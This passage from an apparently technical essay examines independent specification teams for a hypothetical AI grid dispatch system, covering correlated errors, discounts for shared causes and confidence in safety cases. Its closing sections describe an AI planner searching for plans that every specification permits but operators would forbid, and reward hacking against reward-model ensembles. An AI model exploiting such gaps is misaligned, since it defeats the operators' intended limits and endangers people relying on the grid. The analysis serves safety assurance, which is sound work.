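Rovai judged the programs by what they computed, first on an invented catalogue and then on the real files. In the invented catalogue, the number of objects doubled from one combination of GCAT code and CelesTrak status to the next (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on), so any total showed which combinations a program had counted. A total of 5, for example, could only be 1 plus 4.

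On the real files, 72 of the 75 programs returned 932. One returned zero because it misread the file, and two stopped without giving a count. Only one of those two would have exposed the original mistake, by listing the codes that nobody had classified.

Supplying the definitions hardly helped, since 29 of those 30 programs still returned 932. One contained a statement that it worked "straight from the phase documentation". Another contained a correct note that an object may survive a collision, but still grouped the codes in the same way as the faulty program. A reviewer who saw the new variable names and the comments citing GCAT could easily have mistaken these programs for independent work.

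The experiment covered one task and one company's models. Rovai had to repeat an earlier run because it used a paraphrase of the code that didn't contain the error. The models also saw the first program before writing the second, which an independent team would not. The result of 72 out of 75 shows that a project can't get an independent specification by giving an AI model the first team's draft and asking for another, but it doesn't show how often a model starting from scratch would make the same mistake. Rovai concludes that asking for independence is not enough, and that a project must control what goes into a check and then test what it computes.

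### What separate teams still share

Separate specification teams are unlikely to import the same file of definitions without noticing, but they share other things, some of which the project gives them on purpose.

| What the teams share | Errors it tends to make common | Can a project separate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of intent | Misread intent, omitted cases | The wording, but not the intent |
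| Hazard list | Omitted cases | Yes, each team can write its own |
| World model and vocabulary | Wrong assumptions, cases that no team can express | Rarely |
| Specification language | Slips in notation | Yes, if each team is fluent in its own |
| Training and standards | Omitted cases, misread intent | Partly, by hiring from different fields |
| AI assistants | Slips, misread intent, omitted cases | Partly, because different models share errors |
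| Reviewers | Whatever the reviewer overlooks | Yes, with more reviewers |
| Client's incentives | Lenient readings, expensive cases left out | Yes, if someone else pays a team |

The teams must all be trying to specify the same thing, so they need a common **statement of intent**. If that statement is wrong, redundancy produces what Bishop calls "high conformity to the wrong specification". The project can at least vary the wording. For example, two grid operators could each brief a different team in their own words, and only one might say "a fault" in the singular.

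**Hazard lists** are easier to separate, and the nuclear regulators list separate teams for deriving requirements as good practice. The teams should also use different methods. One team could go through the grid's equipment and ask how each part might fail, while the other starts from an overheated line and works backwards to its causes. If both used the same industry checklist, they would probably miss the same hazards.

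The **specification language** matters because people misunderstand it in similar ways. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested how well people understood a basic form of temporal logic, surveying students in three successive years of a logic course and 29 researchers, most of whom worked in formal methods. The researchers made errors similar to the students'. Translating English into logic, which the grid teams also have to do, caused the most errors.

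Writing the specifications in different languages may make them more independent. Littlewood and Strigini expect little benefit from two similar notations and more from two different styles, such as one that states properties and one that describes steps. But they mention an experiment in which programmers who had to write a control program in Prolog, a logic-based language, used it to imitate an ordinary programming language. That probably made the program worse without making it much more diverse.

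Engineers with the same training can have the same blind spots, and training is harder to vary. A project can hire someone from another field, but that person will need to learn about the grid, probably from the same engineers.

AI assistants could undo much of the separation between human teams. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, especially if they came from the same company or were both more accurate. A safety project would naturally choose the most accurate models, whose errors are more likely to match.

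Adding more models doesn't remove the problem, and using several suppliers may not either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI models was equivalent to about 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. In a small exploratory test in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), models from two companies sometimes chose the same wrong answer with high confidence, though the overlap was not always statistically significant.

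*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so investigating every disagreement could have exposed nearly all the errors, including many that voting hid. A grid project could let only one team draft with AI, and bring in AI critics for the other teams after they froze their drafts.

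A project with few expert **reviewers** has to choose between keeping its teams independent and giving each team all the available expertise. Littlewood and Strigini imagine a project with only two inspectors, each expert in a different aspect of the system. If each team gets one inspector, neither inspector can carry ideas between the teams, but each team lacks half the expertise. If both inspectors see both drafts, the drafts should improve, but the teams may start to think alike. In that case, Littlewood and Strigini would restrict how the inspectors communicate, so that they don't steer both designs.

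The **client's incentives** can push every team's errors in the same direction. If the grid company pays all three teams and wants to keep its cheapest power stations running, each team has a reason to settle doubtful cases by permitting the overload. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software warns of similar pressure on people who assess reactor software, and requires them to be organisationally independent of the supplier. A regulator or an insurer could pay one of the grid teams instead. But the task force also warns that independent assessors may lack information and familiarity with the system, and an outside specification team could too.

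### Why the world model is hard to separate

The world model is the hardest of these to separate, because a specification has to be written in the model's terms. Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model detailed enough to express the specification.

Dalrymple and colleagues' definition allows several world models, so each team could have its own. Suppose team A's model compares the load on each line with a fixed rating and the team forbids long overloads, while team C's model calculates the temperature of the metal and the team forbids hot lines. A computer can't search for a history that one formula permits and the other forbids until somebody writes down how load, wind and sunshine determine temperature. That translation is a new definition that both teams share. If its author assumes a breezy day, the comparison may miss an error that team C's model could have revealed.

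The project could skip the comparison and require the AI system to satisfy each specification within that specification's own world model. Nuclear engineers do something similar, which they call functional diversity. One protection system might shut the reactor down when the temperature is too high, and another when the pressure is too high. The regulators want functional diversity wherever possible. On the grid, a temperature limit could protect a line even if the line's rating was wrong.

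If the formulas in two specifications are about different things, the project loses most of the evidence it would get from their agreement. It could recover some by testing both specifications against recorded events. If engineers had measured loads and temperatures during a past storm, for example, they could check whether each specification would have permitted what happened. But such records can't test the specifications against kinds of events that haven't happened yet.

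Two programs with very different tasks can still rely on the same model. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of one program that manages a computer's files and another that checks them for damage. Both rely on the same description of how the computer stores its files, so an error in that description could cause errors in both.

### Tracing each definition to its source

Rovai proposes finding these connections by having a program list every definition that two computations both import. In the satellite project, these were four lists of codes and two routines for loading files. Somebody then has to check each definition against its original source, because a second computation that uses the same definition can't test it.

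A specification project can do the same for every term, number and condition in its formulas, tracing who chose each one and on what basis until it reaches a measurement, a document or a person. If two formulas trace an item to the same source, the teams' agreement on that item doesn't count as independent evidence. For example, all three grid formulas contain the number fifteen because the operators' sentence does. Their agreement shows that the teams copied the number correctly, but not that a line can safely stay overloaded for that long.

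A shared definition can still be sound. The line ratings, for example, might come from years of careful measurement. The safety case can then cite those measurements, but they would be just as convincing if only one team had written a specification.

Omissions are harder to trace because a formula that leaves out second faults has no term for them. The project therefore also needs a list of situations, and should ask each team how its draft treats each one and why. If the drafts agree only because nobody thought about a situation, the agreement does not count as evidence. Such an omission caused the satellite project's worst error. Nobody had decided what a docking code meant, so the software treated it as "still in orbit" by default. If the software had assigned no status to unclassified codes, it would have found 208 disagreements, all of them real.

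No program can list what people learned at university or what an AI model learned in training, so the project has to ask the authors about their backgrounds and keep logs of the tools they used. Tracing shows only where a definition came from, not whether it is right. For the first correction, Rovai went back to GCAT's documentation and still misread it.

### What comparison does to independence

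Teams can influence one another before they see each other's drafts. In a NASA experiment, coordinators sent every question and its answer to all the programming teams. Littlewood and Strigini note that this risked spreading one programmer's view of the problem to everyone. They would rather have the coordinators send out only the answers that matter to all the teams, as formal corrections without the questioner's reasoning. The teams still share each correction, so their later agreement on that point doesn't count as independent evidence.

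A project should still answer its teams' questions. Before Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777, it had worked on the 7J7, where constant questions and clarifications "irreparably undermined the independence of the three teams". Littlewood and Strigini think Boeing gave too much weight to separation. The questions presumably improved the requirements, and therefore every version of the software. A grid project should also put the correctness of its specifications ahead of their independence, and accept that agreement between them is then weaker evidence.

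The separation ends completely once the teams compare drafts. Suppose teams A and B have each made five errors, and one is the same in both. The comparison exposes the other eight, and the teams correct them. Each draft now has one error instead of five, but the share of team A's errors that team B repeats has risen from one in five to all of them. Littlewood and Strigini similarly point out that testing programs against each other mostly removes the faults they don't share.

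The final agreement is also weak evidence because the teams keep revising until they agree. Team B might accept team A's reading because it is right, or because team A argued more confidently. Only the frozen first drafts show what the teams concluded separately. Independent evidence about the revised specification would require a new team that hasn't seen any of the drafts.

To support even a modest claim, the project must keep records that let an outsider reconstruct who knew what, and when. *Software fault tolerance* recommends that a coordinating team handle all communication in writing and store it, so that investigators can later look for "fault leaks", the routes by which a mistake might have passed between teams. For specifications, the records should include:

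- each frozen draft, with proof of its date;
- everything each team received, including the version of the world model;
- every question to the operators, the answer, and who saw it;
- the exact AI models each team used, with the prompts and outputs;
- the authors' and reviewers' backgrounds, and who paid them;
- every difference between the drafts, and the reason for its resolution.

Details that seem trivial can matter later. The records of Rovai's first experiment with AI models gave only the short names "sonnet" and "haiku", so nobody can now tell which versions produced the results.

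### Three teams on the grid

Suppose team A works for the company that built the dispatch system, team B is a university group that specialises in logic, and team C is an engineering consultancy with a former control-room operator. The teams have never communicated, and each has its own reviewer and has written its own hazard list.

The teams still share the operators' sentence, the world model with its line ratings, the vocabulary, and the temporal logic. The engineers in teams A and C trained on the same industry standards. Teams A and B use AI assistants from different suppliers, and the grid company pays everyone. Tracing the main points in their formulas gives the following result.

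| Point in the specification | Where it came from | Credit for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The limit is fifteen minutes | The operators' sentence | None |
| A line is overloaded above its rating | The world model | None |
| Planned disconnections are not faults | Each team's reading of the sentence | Some, if the briefing didn't settle it |
| A second fault doesn't restart the clock | Each team's hazard list | Some, because the sentence doesn't suggest it |
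| How the formula expresses the time limit | Each team's drafting | The most, though all use the same logic |

The fourth row would be different if all three drafts let a second fault restart the clock. Their agreement wouldn't count as evidence, because the sentence mentions only "a fault" and its wording could have led every team to overlook the problem. If all three forbid the longer overload, the wording can't explain why they agree. Agreement is better evidence when it goes against the influence of a shared source.

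At most, the project could claim that three teams translated the same sentence before any contact with each other, using the same vocabulary and world model, and that their formulas gave the same answers on a stated list of situations. This agreement is evidence against slips and misreadings peculiar to one team. It is not evidence about whether the ratings are right, whether fifteen minutes is safe, or what happens in situations that the world model leaves out. The project also can't claim that the teams' errors were statistically independent just because they worked separately, since some situations are harder than others for everyone.

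The project would have to leave some situations off the list. Team B's draft treated planned disconnections as faults, and teams A and C disagreed about the overload that lasts until 12:29. The project can say it found and corrected those errors, but not that the teams independently agreed on the corrected rule.

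## How a safety case should discount agreement

A project can find out which agreements between its teams deserve credit by tracing definitions to their sources. Whoever writes the safety case must then decide how much credit to give them. Engineers have several methods for reducing the credit given to redundant equipment to account for shared failures. For the same two teams, these methods give answers that differ by up to a factor of 100.

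### Four discounts for the same two teams

Suppose, for illustration, that two teams each specify a rule that must cover 22 hazards, and each team has a 1% chance of getting any given hazard wrong. If a team's errors on different hazards are unrelated, it has about a 20% chance of getting at least one wrong. The AI system must satisfy both specifications, so a hazard is missed only if both teams get it wrong.

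Multiplying the two error rates, as if the errors were independent, gives a joint error rate of 0.0001 for each hazard. That is a useful benchmark, but given the results of the experiments with separately written programs, a safety case shouldn't rely on it.

Equipment engineers often use the *beta-factor method*, which appears in IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems. They assume that a fraction β of each component's failures come from causes that disable all the redundant components at once, and that the rest are independent. If one component fails with probability p, two fail together with probability

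**βp + ((1 − β)p)².**

If β is 0.25, both specification teams would get a given hazard wrong with probability 0.0026. Nearly all of that probability comes from the shared term, βp.

For hardware, β is based on experience. Industrial plants run large numbers of similar valves, pumps and sensors for decades, and engineers can count how many failures disabled a whole redundant group. The causes are often physical, such as heat, damp or a technician who miscalibrates every sensor on the same day. The standard has a checklist that scores a design on factors such as physical separation, different technologies and staff training, and converts the score into a β of at most about 10% for a pair.

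Nobody has comparable records for specification authors. The PODS reactor project's figure of 22% is the closest thing to a measured β, but the project found only seven relevant faults. The hardware checklist doesn't transfer either, because working in separate rooms doesn't protect two teams from a flaw in the text they both read, the way it protects two sensors from the same leak.

The result is little more than β times p, so it depends heavily on β, and any dispute over β is also a dispute over the result. With β at 0.02, the lowest figure from the software experiments, the result falls to 0.0003, and with β at 0.5 it rises to 0.005. Adding a third team lowers the result by almost nothing, because the method assumes that a shared cause misleads every team. By contrast, a third team halved the error rate in the model where situations vary in difficulty.

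### A second specification that might be perfect

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) try to avoid estimating the overlap. Their idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it had no faults, so its designers only had to show that it would fail at most once in a thousand emergencies. The other is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

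For such a pair, Littlewood and Rushby multiply the complex system's failure rate by the probability that the simple one is imperfect, meaning that it would fail in at least one emergency. On the grid, team A has a 0.01 chance of getting a given hazard wrong and team B has a 0.2 chance of getting anything wrong, so the product is 0.002.

The multiplication relies on the worst-case assumption that system B, if imperfect, fails whenever the complex system, A, does. Under this assumption, it doesn't matter where the two systems' faults lie. If an assessor already knows how often A fails, learning that B has a fault somewhere doesn't help predict whether A will fail in the next emergency.

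A shared brief leaves that step intact, but an assessor who doesn't know the true probabilities and multiplies two best estimates instead can get a bound that is too low. Suppose one brief in five is misleading. After a misleading brief, team B always makes an error somewhere and team A gets 4% of hazards wrong. After a clear brief, B's specification is perfect and A gets 0.25% wrong. On average, A still gets 1% wrong and B is still imperfect one time in five, so the product is still 0.002. But both teams do worse after the same briefs, so the correct bound is 0.2 × 0.04, or 0.008, which is only slightly better than the 0.01 for team A alone.

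Littlewood and Rushby anticipate this difficulty and add a term C, the probability that something common to both systems defeats them:

**C + P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect).**

For a well-designed pair, they suggest one in 100,000 for C. British assessors commonly reject claims much stronger than that for any system, however good the evidence. If A has a failure rate of one in 1,000 and B has a one-in-100 chance of being imperfect, the total is one in 50,000, half of which comes from C.

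Littlewood and Rushby describe an incident that shows what C has to cover. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and whichever one the system judged healthier was supposed to command the pumps. That computer had a fault that stopped its commands from getting out. A separate device could detect low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. They attribute both problems to a single mistaken idea of how to judge a computer's health, which appeared in the requirements for several parts of the aircraft.

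The formula is useful only when C is small, because it assumes that a common fault makes both systems fail every time. For the grid project, where one brief in five is misleading, it would give a figure above 0.2, twenty times a single team's error rate. The method therefore suits projects where there is little doubt about the brief, but such doubt is one of the main reasons for hiring a second specification team.

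The 0.2 also needs support. The strongest evidence that software is perfect includes a proof against a trusted specification, but such a proof doesn't help when the specification itself is in doubt. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* instead uses the track record of similar earlier systems. A firm that had written many specifications could likewise count how many turned out to contain an error.

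The size of the second specification matters too. If the chance of error on each hazard is 0.01, the chance of imperfection is about 0.2 with 22 hazards but 0.87 with 200, and the larger specification adds almost nothing to the safety case. The method therefore favours a deliberately short second specification, such as "no line is overloaded for more than fifteen minutes in any hour". This rule doesn't mention faults, so it can't misdefine them, and the operators can check it quickly. It would forbid some harmless overloads, and it still depends on the line ratings.

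An assessor may also be unsure of both figures. Littlewood and Rushby quote a result that lets the assessor "multiply the claims and add the doubts" without assuming independence. Someone who is 90% sure that A's error rate is below 0.01, and 80% sure that B's chance of imperfection is below 0.2, can be 70% sure that the combined rate is below 0.002. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues also consider the difficulty that an assessor's beliefs about the two systems are unlikely to be independent.

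### Choosing a discount

The last option is to give agreement no credit and leave the figure at 0.01. The second team may still make the grid safer, but the safety case doesn't depend on it.

| Method | Both teams wrong about a given hazard | Both wrong about at least one of 22 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.0001 | about 0.2% | Errors aren't independent |
| Beta factor, β = 0.25 | about 0.0026 | about 5% | No good data on β |
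| Possibly perfect | 0.002 | about 4% | A shared brief can raise 0.002 to 0.008 |
| No credit | 0.01 | about 20% | Ignores a real benefit |

Giving no credit for agreement is the sensible default for a specification project, and the only defensible choice for anything both teams took from the same source. The beta factor is reasonable for points the teams settled separately, provided the safety case presents β as a judgement and shows how the result changes with it. The possibly-perfect argument should be used only for a short second specification written from a different brief.

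### The limit set by shared causes

A regulator will also want to know how likely the agreed specification is to contain any error. Let s be the probability that a shared cause, such as a misleading brief, has put the same error into every team's draft. Even if all other errors are independent, and the teams find and correct every one by comparing drafts, any error from the shared cause will remain. The probability that the agreed specification is wrong is then s, however many teams agree.

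Suppose a team has a 20% chance of error when it works alone, and s is 5%. The other 15 percentage points come from the team's own mistakes. Comparison with a second team removes those, so agreement lowers the chance of error from 20% to 5% and no further. Multiplying the teams' chances of error would instead give 4% for two teams, 0.8% for three and about one in ten million for ten.

These figures match the beta-factor example, in which one team has a 20% chance of getting at least one of 22 hazards wrong and the shared part comes to about 5%. A real project would probably do somewhat worse than s, because teams can make different mistakes that permit the same unsafe history, and the operators may settle a difference wrongly. To get below s, a project has to change what the teams share or check it directly. It could commission a second brief from another operator or measure the temperature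 of the lines.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that memory errors limit how much confidence repeated testing can give in cryptography. Programs that need a large prime number often use a test that catches at least three-quarters of non-primes each time it runs. After 64 runs, the chance of accepting a non-prime should be at most one in 2¹²⁸. But a memory error can flip a single bit in the program and make it accept every number. Gunn and colleagues estimate the chance of that at about 2.6 in ten trillion over a month. This is more than 2⁸⁰ times the theoretical figure, and running the test again does not reduce it.

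### When unanimity should raise suspicion

The 5% limit applies to teams that reach agreement by correcting their differences. If the teams' frozen first drafts already match, the agreement may itself be evidence of a shared cause.

Suppose that the shared cause, when present, makes all the drafts identical, perhaps because every team copied the same faulty formula from a textbook. When it is absent, each team has a chance e of making a visible mistake of its own, and the drafts match only if no team does. After n drafts match at the first attempt, the chance that they are all wrong is

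**s / (s + (1 − s)(1 − e)ⁿ).**

To keep each team's overall chance of error at 20%, e must be about 0.158.

| Teams whose first drafts match | Chance that they are all wrong |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6.9% |
| 3 | 8.1% |
| 5 | 11% |
| 10 | 23% |
| 20 | 62% |

Two matching drafts are much stronger evidence of safety than one draft, but ten matching drafts are weaker evidence than one. Without a common source, ten teams would disagree about something 82% of the time, so a perfect match is evidence that they had one. With twenty teams, a common source is the more likely explanation for a perfect match.

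Gunn and colleagues found that further agreement among witnesses at a police identity parade can lower the probability that the suspect is guilty. In the experiments they used, witnesses picked out a guilty suspect 52% of the time. Gunn and colleagues estimated that witnesses would pick an innocent suspect about 13% of the time. They then supposed that one parade in a hundred was so biased that 90% of witnesses would choose the suspect, guilty or not. Starting from even odds, the probability of guilt peaked below 95% after three unanimous witnesses, then fell as more agreed. They compare this to a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant in a capital case if all the judges voted to convict.

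Unanimity is suspicious only when disagreement would be normal. In *Overwhelming evidence?* (2016), Derek Abbott, one of the paper's authors, gives an example where it would not be suspicious. If the suspect had held the witnesses hostage for a month, everyone would expect them to identify the same person. Similarly, ten grid teams should all write "fifteen minutes". But if the brief doesn't mention planned disconnections and all ten teams treat them the same way, somebody should ask why.

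A blog post, also called *Too good to be true*, disputes the claim that enough unanimous witnesses are no better than a random guess, and suggests that it may rely on an independence assumption. The result depends on how the bias works. In the parade example, a biased parade carries no information about guilt. Gunn and colleagues show that if a faulty test still carries a little information, confidence falls at first but eventually recovers. For specifications, it matters whether the shared cause also prevents other disagreements. A misleading sentence in the brief may put the same error in every draft without making the teams any less likely to make their own mistakes. Matching drafts are then equally likely with or without the shared error, so the chance of error stays at 5% for any number of teams.

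A project can check whether its teams disagreed about as often as expected. Two independent teams with the error rates above would agree on all 22 hazards about 64% of the time, so a perfect match would not be suspicious. On a list of 200 hazards, they would agree on all of them only 2% of the time. If that happened, the project should first look for a leaked draft, a copied formula or an AI model that both teams used, though the teams might also have made fewer errors than expected.

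### Combining agreement with other evidence

Safety engineers often support one claim with two separate arguments, which they call *legs*. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) lists several kinds of pair. In one kind, which is very close to author redundancy, both legs use exactly the same evidence, but different teams of experts analyse it without communicating.

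They call two legs independent if the doubt left by both together is the product of the doubts left by each, so two legs that each give 90% confidence would together give 99%. They think independence is unlikely in practice, because an expert who finds that one leg rests on a false assumption will start to doubt the other too.

In one of their examples, each leg leaves a 10% doubt even if its assumptions are true, and there is a 10% chance that they are false. A single leg then gives 81% confidence. The gain from a second leg of the same kind depends on how likely both sets of assumptions are to be false together:

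| Chance that both legs' assumptions are false | Confidence from two legs |
|---|---|
| 10% (they are always false together) | 81% |
| 5% | 85.5% |
| 1% | 89.1% |

Two grid teams that trust the same line ratings belong in the first row with respect to those ratings. A different kind of evidence can help more. When Bloomfield and Littlewood combined a testing leg that gave 81% confidence with a proof that gave 90%, and treated the two legs' assumptions as independent, confidence rose to 98.1%. The grid project might therefore gain more from comparing one specification with records of past storms than from hiring a third team.

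Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, examined a pair like this in more detail. One leg was a proof that a program met its specification, and the other was a long run of tests without a failure. The specification might be wrong, and so might the *oracle*, which decides whether the program has passed a test. They used a Bayesian network, which models how uncertain quantities depend on one another, to calculate how much doubt should remain that the program would fail less than once in a thousand uses.

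One calculation assumed a 20% chance that the specification was wrong and a program that had passed 4,602 tests. The remaining doubt was 0.022% if the oracle was certain to be right whenever the specification was wrong, but 9.8%, more than 400 times as much, if the oracle was certain to be wrong too. On the grid, one team's formula could act as the specification and another's as the oracle, so the same test results could be very strong or rather weak evidence, depending on what the teams shared.

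Littlewood and Wright also found that favourable evidence can lower confidence. In one example, the tests alone raised confidence from 80% to 99.96%, but adding a successful proof lowered it to 96.7%. They had assumed that a program would always pass a check against a wrong specification, so the proof was also evidence that the specification might be wrong. That cast doubt on the oracle, and therefore on the tests. They accept that some of the beliefs in this example seem unrealistic, and they don't know whether real experts would run into the effect. The example still suggests a precaution for the grid. A formula that forbids too little is easier to satisfy, so if all three proofs are surprisingly easy, someone should check what the formulas forbid.

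In a more ordinary example, each leg alone left a doubt of 12%, and the two together left 4.5%. That is a substantial reduction, but multiplying the two doubts would have given 1.4%.

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) proposes a simple way to include doubt about independence, which is to attach a "sideclaim" to each step of an argument, stating the conditions under which the step is sound. In the paper's example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and an automatic analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two methods are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. But if the assessor is only 90% confident in the sideclaim that the methods are diverse and independent enough, the combined confidence falls to 99.5% × 90%, or about 89.5%.

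That is lower than the 95% from testing alone, so a weakly supported claim of independence can leave a project with less calculated confidence than no claim at all. The drop seems too harsh, because the tests keep their value when the independence claim fails. Bloomfield and Rushby also give a safer rule for legs that may overlap by an unknown amount: take the confidence from the better leg and add nothing for the other. For specification teams, this is the no-credit method.

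### Confidence in AI safety cases

Similar arithmetic makes high confidence hard to reach in safety cases for advanced AI. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) studied a small part of an argument that an AI system lacks the ability to help with cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of which had to hold. Reaching 95% confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each component, and they doubt that anyone could achieve this where the components involve judgements about the future. They suggest that several diverse arguments for the same claim might help, though that would depend on how far the arguments shared errors.

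Barrett and colleagues also propose using AI models instead of human experts to estimate the probabilities. The estimates would be easier to reproduce, but AI models often make the same mistakes, so agreement among them would need discounting too. Even so, Barrett and colleagues found that trying to produce the numbers improved the safety case. They recommend that people from outside the company look for flaws in the case.

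*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) applies the question to AI safety as a whole. Many developers plan to rely on several imperfect safety measures, hoping that one will work where another fails. If ten measures each fail one time in ten and their failures are independent, all ten fail together one time in ten billion. If the measures always fail together, all ten fail one time in ten. The beta-factor method, with β at 0.25, gives about one time in 40, which is a quarter of the rate for measures that always fail together.

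Dung and Mai checked seven AI alignment techniques against seven conditions in which they might fail, such as a sudden jump in AI capabilities. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these weaknesses but also differ notably. They would often prioritize a technique that fails in different conditions from the rest, even if it is less reliable by itself. They also warn that a mathematical guarantee may use too narrow a definition of safety. A proof that a system meets a narrow specification would add little protection if the other safety measures relied on the same definition.

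### A safety-case fragment for the grid

A safety case for the dispatch system should separate the probability stated in a claim from the confidence that the claim is true. Barrett and colleagues compare this confidence to a weather forecaster's track record. If forecasts of sunshine turn out right 19 times in 20, people can have 95% confidence in the next one, whatever it predicts.

The main claim in the fragment would be that *in any year, with probability at least 0.9997, the dispatch system permits no overload that the operators would want forbidden*. The 0.9997 comes from three proofs, each leaving a 0.0001 chance of failure. The confidence figures below are illustrative.

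| Supporting claim | Evidence | Main reason for doubt | What the case may state |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system satisfies all three specifications in the world model | Machine-checked proofs | A fault in the checking tools | 1% doubt |
| The specifications match the operators' intent on the listed situations | Frozen drafts, their comparison, and the operators' rulings | Every team read the same sentence | 5% doubt, the assumed value of s |
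| The line ratings and the fifteen-minute limit are safe | Temperature measurements | Few measurements on hot, still days | 2% doubt, with no credit for agreement |
| The list of situations leaves out nothing important | Three hazard lists made by different methods | Hazards that nobody knows about | A description in words, with no figure |

The second row also needs a sideclaim, supported by the project's records, that the teams wrote their first drafts separately. If the sideclaim is false, the row's doubt goes back up to 20%, the figure for a single team.

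The main claim depends on every supporting claim, so a cautious assessor can add together the doubts about each one. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend this for safety cases in general, because it gives very low confidence in long arguments, but they still consider it appropriate for some steps. The three figures add up to 8%, which leaves 92% confidence. The case should describe the 92% as an upper limit, because the 8% doesn't include any doubt about hazards missing from the list.

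The safety case should also show how much of the result depends on the discount.

| Treatment of agreement | Doubt about intent | Overall confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No credit | 20% | at most 77% |
| Shared causes at 10% | 10% | at most 87% |
| Shared causes at 5% | 5% | at most 92% |

A regulator can then see that 15 percentage points of the confidence come from author redundancy, and can reject those points without redoing the rest of the case. Better proofs would hardly change the total. Cutting each proof's chance of failure from 0.0001 to 0.000001 would allow a more strongly worded claim but leave the 5% doubt about intent unchanged.

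Even 92% is far too low for a system whose failure could be catastrophic. To raise that figure much further, the grid company would need protection that doesn't depend on the specifications, such as devices that measure a line's temperature and disconnect it before it sags. The safety case would have to show that these devices don't use the same ratings as the dispatch system.

The figures would also need updating. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists assessments of confidence and maintenance throughout a system's life among the standard features of safety cases. If the operators reword their rule or the company replaces the world model, the old drafts no longer support the claim about intent. Experience might reduce the doubt over time. *Conservative bounds for the pfd* shows how to revise a cautious estimate for two separately developed systems after they have handled a number of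 demands without failing. On the grid, each storm could count as a demand, but only if someone checks afterwards how long the lines were really overloaded and asks the operators whether they would have allowed it.

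## Whether redundancy holds against an AI that searches for gaps

Reliability models such as Eckhardt and Lee's take an average over situations as they normally arise. Lightning strikes a grid regardless of what the specifications permit, so a rare gap in them seldom matters. But the decisions of an AI system that plans ahead help determine which situations the grid gets into. If breaking the operators' intended rule saves money, a system built to cut costs will tend towards situations in which every specification permits the violation.

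Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this danger as Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a goal. A concept like harm is hard to define, so developers may substitute a proxy that is easier to measure. The proxy may match people's judgement in normal situations but stop matching it once an AI system optimises against it. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate if the system it governs is good at planning.

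An earlier example shows how an AI could exploit a gap that all three formulas share. After faults at noon and 12:14, team A's corrected formula and team C's formula both permit an overload until 12:28 with a one-minute dip at 12:15. Team B's formula does too, if it differs from team A's only in counting planned disconnections as faults. With a simple dispatch program, a dip at exactly 12:15 would be very unlikely, so an average over normal operation would give it almost no weight. But a planner looking for the cheapest schedule that passes all three formulas could easily produce it, because the overload keeps cheap power stations running and a one-minute dip is enough to satisfy team C's formula.

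### A search over a thousand plans

Call a plan a *gap plan* if all three specifications permit it but the operators would want it forbidden. In the earlier illustration, where some situations are harder than others, all three teams err on 0.125% of situations. Suppose that all these errors permit something unsafe, and that a planner draws N plans independently, each leading to a situation with its normal frequency. The chance that at least one is a gap plan is

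**1 − (1 − 0.00125)ᴺ.**

For 1,000 plans, that is about 71%.

This assumes that every project has a gap of the same size, which would be roughly true if there were many kinds of hard situations and each team missed a different half of them. If the hard situations all involve second faults, and half of teams forget second faults altogether, one project in eight has a gap covering 1% of situations and the other seven have almost none. The average gap is still 0.125%, but the AI's search for gaps goes differently.

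| Plans considered | One team | Three teams, scattered omissions | Three teams, a single kind of omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.125% | 0.125% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 12% | 7.9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 71% | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 12.5% |

(The one-team column also assumes scattered omissions.) For a single plan, three teams are eight times safer than one. With scattered omissions, a search over 10,000 plans removes that advantage. With a single kind of omission, the risk levels off at 12.5%, because seven projects in eight have almost nothing for the search to find. Under heavy search, the risk depends on whether a gap exists and hardly on its size.

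The planner must also prefer gap plans. If it chose at random among its 1,000 candidates, it would still pick a gap plan only 0.125% of the time. The preference is plausible on the grid, because the rule exists to stop something profitable. Even an ordinary cost-cutting program would favor gap plans to some extent.

The 71% figure assumes independent draws, so it could be too high or too low. It is too high if the candidates are all variations on one plan, because 1,000 of them explore much less than 1,000 random draws. The planner can't cause lightning, but it can decide how heavily loaded the lines are when lightning strikes. If it learns that plans near the limit cost less and generates more of them, 71% is too low.

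### Ensembles of reward models

The closest experiments use *reward models*, AI models trained to score answers the way people would. Developers train a language model to earn high scores, or have it write many answers and keep the one with the highest score. Either method can find answers that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. One defence is to combine the scores of several reward models, in the hope that they make different mistakes.

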